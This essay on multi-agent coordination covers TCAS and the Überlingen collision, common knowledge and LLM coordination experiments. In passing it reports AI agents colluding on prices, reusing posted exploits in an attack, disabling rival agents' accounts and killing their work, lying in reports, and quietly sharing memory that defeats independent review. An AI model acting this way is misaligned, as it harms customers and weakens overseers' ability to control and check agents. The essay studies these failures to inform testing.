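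Crash rates also leave out most of what went wrong in the blackout. They don't include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late or a pedestrian who jumps out of the way in time. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found both disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Some of the delays may come from the same caution that prevents crashes, since a car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit fewer people but block more roads.

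Regulators have not relied on the crash record alone to judge safety. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo in November 2026 to stop driving on the state's freeways. Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

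## Safeguards: fixed rules, channels, variety and testing whole populations

A car and a pedestrian can watch each other for a few seconds and work out who will go first. Two airliners approaching each other at night can't rely on that, so they carry a system that gives each crew an instruction.

### How aircraft avoid each other

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a unit on board each aircraft. An accident study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, describes how it works at cruising altitude:

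1. The unit sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. From the replies it calculates how long remains until the closest approach.
2. With 48 seconds left, it issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for the other aircraft. The crew shouldn't manoeuvre yet, because neither side knows which way the other will go.
3. With 35 seconds left, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend".
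4. The units keep checking, and can strengthen or reverse the instruction if the aircraft are still too close.

If two identical collision-avoidance units followed the rule "climb when another aircraft gets close", both aircraft would climb and stay in each other's way, like two copies of a program that both keep to the north wall of a corridor. TCAS avoids this with a radio link between the units. The crews don't need to talk to each other, as long as each follows its unit's instructions.

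On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller was working alone at two screens and noticed the danger late. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the collision.

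| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb". The crew begins to descend | TCAS: "descend". The crew begins to descend two seconds later |
| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
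| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent to the controller, who is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had relied on the controller, who never told the Boeing to change height. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed roughly that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet.

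Each crew followed its training. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing's operator taught its crews to follow TCAS even when the controller contradicted it. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and investigators thought pilots could read this as giving the controller priority.

The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS promptly and would have been safer ignoring it. A fixed rule that works well when everyone follows it can therefore be worse than no rule when another party follows a different one.

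A similar mix of responses had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend, while its TCAS unit instructed it to climb. The crew followed the controller, and the other aircraft also descended, as its own unit instructed. The pilots saw each other in time, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

International rules that took effect in November 2003 stressed that crews must follow TCAS instructions and must not manoeuvre against them. A 2008 version of TCAS could also reverse its instructions in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, which limits the damage when one crew breaks the rule.

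AI agents could have the same trouble wherever a shared rule conflicts with another instruction. If two companies' robotaxis adopt a common right-of-way rule, the companies also need to agree on whether a remote operator can override it. Numbering the forks has the same weakness, because the philosophers can deadlock again if the one who should start with the right fork starts with the left.

### Rules for many situations

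TCAS covers a single situation, whereas two robots tidying a house would need rules for many. *Great Minds Think Alike*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, proposes a way to prepare them. The method, Contextual Tacit Communication, has two stages:

1. Before deployment, a language model scores how well possible actions serve the whole team. The method uses these scores to find situations where agents are likely to clash or duplicate each other's work, and turns them into written rules.
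2. During the task, each agent looks up the rules that fit its current situation and adds them to its prompt. The agents send no messages, and the method doesn't retrain the model.

The method improved cooperation over the baselines on three sets of teamwork tasks for simulated robots. It also ran faster than methods in which agents exchange messages.

The weak point of this method may be how agents look up rules. Each agent sees only part of its surroundings, so two agents in the same room could retrieve incompatible rules. The rules also can't be expected to help with a partner that doesn't have them, so good results within one team are little evidence of how well robots from different companies would coordinate.

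### What messages can't guarantee

A classic result in computer science shows that two agents exchanging messages over an unreliable link can never be completely sure what the other will do. This limits how much a channel can help, even though giving agents one seems simpler than preparing rules for every situation.

In the coordinated attack problem, two divisions of an army camp on hills above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

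Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explain why they never attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through:

1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet.
2. General B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. B doesn't know that, so B can't be sure that A is ready to attack.
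3. A confirms the confirmation, but now A doesn't know whether this message arrived, and so on.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, so it didn't need the fewest. A plan with no messages can't work either, because B would never hear about the attack.

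What the generals lack is common knowledge. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$", $E^2\varphi$ for "everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$", and so on. Common knowledge requires every level:

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \dots$$

Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages is enough.

A reliable link doesn't fully solve the problem if the delivery time is uncertain. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Alice sending Bob a message that can take up to a second to arrive. After one second, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. Each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another second, so they never reach all the levels that common knowledge requires. If Alice and Bob share a clock and the message states when she sent it, they have common knowledge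 after one second. In practice no two clocks agree exactly, so Fagin and colleagues conclude that agents can only approximate common knowledge.

### Why near-certainty is usually enough

The generals' difficulty comes from their insistence on being sure. Suppose instead that A decides to attack whatever happens and sends $n$ messengers with the same order, and that B attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger independently gets lost with probability $q$, the generals attack together with probability

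$$1 - q^n.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and three messengers, this is 99.9%. If victory is worth $G$ and attacking alone costs $L$, the plan is better for A than staying in camp when

$$(1-q^n)\,G > q^n L.$$

With three messengers, that holds unless a lone attack is at least 999 times as bad as a victory is good.

Morris and Shin, in *Approximate common knowledge and co-ordination*, review a standard weaker than common knowledge, called common *p*-belief. Each general believes with probability at least $p$ that the attack is on, believes with probability at least $p$ that the other does too, and so on. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the generals can rationally attack, and that models which predict otherwise assume too much common knowledge, including common knowledge that both generals are rational.

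Near-certainty may not be enough when a single failure can do serious harm, as it can with cars. Developers can then design the messages so that losing one does little harm. Suppose neither car goes without permission, and one car sends "you go first" and waits. If the message is lost, both cars wait. If the message were "I'm going first" instead, losing it could leave both cars moving. Waiting can also cause problems, as it did during San Francisco's blackout, when many cars needed a reply at once.

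### One round of messages or several

A single message is enough to solve the number game because one agent speaks and the other follows. Coordination is harder when everyone speaks at once. Hasan and BusiReddyGari let five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash exchange messages at the philosophers' table before each action. Every copy sent a message to all the others in each round, so with more than one round, they could read each other's messages and change their plans before acting.

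| Rounds of messages | Episodes | Deadlock (95% interval) | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |

One round of announcements made no detectable difference. If all five agents announce that they will take the left fork, each learns that the plan will fail, but not how the others will change their plans. Further rounds give them a chance to settle on different actions. With three rounds they did so, even though they took the action they had announced only 76.2% of the time.

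Three rounds also required four to five times as many calls to the model. The prompt that assigned different first forks to odd and even seats eliminated deadlock without extra calls and produced more meals (0.733 per turn). A fixed rule is therefore a better choice where the agents' owners can agree on one. These tests used a single model from 2025, so a stronger model might need fewer rounds.

Brief messages can be more useful when agents need to make the same choice. In a Stag Hunt, players do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer for a player who doubts the others. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou found that letting four players send one word each raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. If all the players say "stag", they have a shared plan, but philosophers who all say "left" still have to settle who will choose differently.

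Channels don't reliably stop agents from making the same choice either. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Although the agents could talk to each other, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. In another experiment, agents without any other way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue, making 2.4 million requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but notes that whether it works depends on the model and its instructions.

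### What else agents do with a channel

A channel that helps agents share a queue can also help them fix prices. In another of its August experiments, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel with no limits on what they could discuss, they used it to collude. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

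Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board where sellers listed their prices. Anthropic describes this as collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price in a competitive market. The markup over the wholesale price would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it. Still, the result fits the earlier pricing experiments, in which agents kept prices high without messages. Removing direct communication stops explicit deals, but tacit collusion remains possible.

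Agents can pass on harmful methods too. In the attack on Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's agents used exploits that others had posted on their message board, and Anderson concludes that the board made the agents more capable.

Some messages are also false. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which one was lying. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

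True messages don't always help either. In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each agent held different facts. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

Developers may prefer to keep agents isolated for these reasons, but isolation can fail without anyone noticing. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that had never been told about each other. Each agent's instructions described a memory store as a convenience for its own work, but the agents shared the store. All four models tested read a partner's intermediate result when one was there. In one set of 50 trials, agents wrote their own half of the work to the store in 48 trials and read a value another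 agent had written in all 50.

The agents may not have intended to coordinate, and how much they shared depended on their instructions. Without a general workflow instruction, three quarters of the GPT-6 Astra agents that found the store empty at the start never wrote their own result to it. For a developer who wants one agent to check another independently, the agents' intentions matter less than whether the reviewer can read the author's work. Removing the chat tool isn't enough if both agents can still write to the same folder.

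### Variety helps with some failures and worsens others

Running different models is another common suggestion. The table collects evidence from the earlier experiments.

| Aim | Effect of mixing models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Harder | Told to match, copies of one model agreed 72% of the time and different models 53% (Ballestero and colleagues) |
| Avoiding crowding | Usually easier | Told to differ, copies gave the same answer 27% of the time and different models 9% (Ballestero and colleagues). With a scarce resource, mixing small models made overloads more common (Johnson) |
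| Preventing collusion | Unreliable | The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that could be chance (Lee) |
| Independent review | Often better | Replacing a second review by the same model with one by a different model raised the share of errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%, though part of the gain may come from a better reviewer (Song) |

An operator therefore has to know which failure matters most. A robotaxi company would want its cars to follow the same conventions at a junction, but not to all take the same shortcut.

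The kind of variety matters as well. Differences in patience or data lowered pricing agents' prices more than a difference in model size did.

Developers can sometimes get the benefits of both sameness and variety by giving every agent the same rule but a different input, such as its own position in a queue or a private random number. The agents then interpret the rule in the same way but act differently. This is easier to control than a mixture of models, whose similarities may be unknown. Somebody has to hand out the positions or numbers, which is simple within one company and harder between competing companies.

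Variety can also arise without planning. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. But it still expects agents facing the same situation to be much more alike than people would be. When 30 of its agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branches the same name. The Coordination Index for that group, which is the chance that two agents picked at random chose the same name, was at least 35%.

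### Why testing one agent at a time misses these failures

Separate tests of the TCAS units and the crews at Überlingen would have revealed no fault, because the units issued opposite instructions as designed and each crew followed its own manual. The fault appeared only when the two crews, the units and the controller acted together.

Hammond and colleagues point out that companies develop and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. They recommend testing models for dangerous abilities that appear in groups, such as collusion, running more open-ended simulations, and checking how well those simulations match real deployments.

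One of Anthropic's experiments shows how much a test of one agent can miss. Three copies of a Claude model each received an instruction to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Each instruction was reasonable, and an agent working alone could have carried it out. But the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work.

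Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before reaching a truce, so the more capable models weren't gentler in every way.

### What a population test should measure

A population test runs many agents together in the combinations that deployment will produce. The results should include the failure rate for each kind of partner, including older versions, competitors' agents and people.

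It should also measure whether agents' choices are correlated. A tester can do this without reading their reasoning, by recording how many agents choose an option in each run and how much that number varies. Rearranging Mori and Johnson's formula for the variance gives

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{Np(1-p)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose fifty agents each take the northern road half the time. If they choose independently, the variance of the number on that road is 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5. If the tester measures a variance of 73.75, that is 5.9 times as high, and the correlation between agents is (5.9 − 1)/49 = 0.1. Two agents with this correlation would take the same road 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose independently, so a test of only two agents could easily miss it.

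Counting failures isn't enough, since agents that all wait never crash. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also measured how much the group got done, how evenly it shared the meals, and how often agents acted as they had said they would. Testers who count only completed work can also miss differences in how agents did it. When Anthropic had groups of agents write a game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their proposed code changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its changes while sharing files with other agents.

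For pricing agents, the test has to measure what customers pay, and compare it with a competitive price.

Agents also need to be tested in groups of different sizes, because failures can become more or less common as a group grows. Tests on small groups alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate failures in larger ones. In the dining philosophers problem, deadlock was much rarer with ten agents than with five. In Anthropic's game project, the share of code changes that agents completed fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

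The test should include problems such as an agent that ignores the shared rule, delayed messages, or a restart of every agent at once. These conditions may need to last for hours, because trouble can build up slowly, as it did in San Francisco's blackout.

### How many runs are enough

Rare failures require a lot of testing. Three rounds of messages produced no deadlocks in 20 episodes, yet the true rate could still be as high as 16%. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 encounters, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without one, because

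$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

The number of combinations also grows quickly. If a group can include more than one agent of the same kind, ten kinds can form 55 pairs and 715 groups of four. Testing every group of four in 3,000 encounters would take over two million runs. That may be feasible in a fast simulation, but not with cars on a test track or with human volunteers, so a tester has to start with the most common or most dangerous combinations.

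A company can test its own fleet this way, but testing how its agents interact with a rival's requires access to both. The companies could exchange test versions, or a regulator could require them to supply their agents to an independent tester. Aviation offers a precedent for checking across companies. According to the FAA, the German investigators recommended measures, including audits, to ensure that all TCAS users respond to it consistently.
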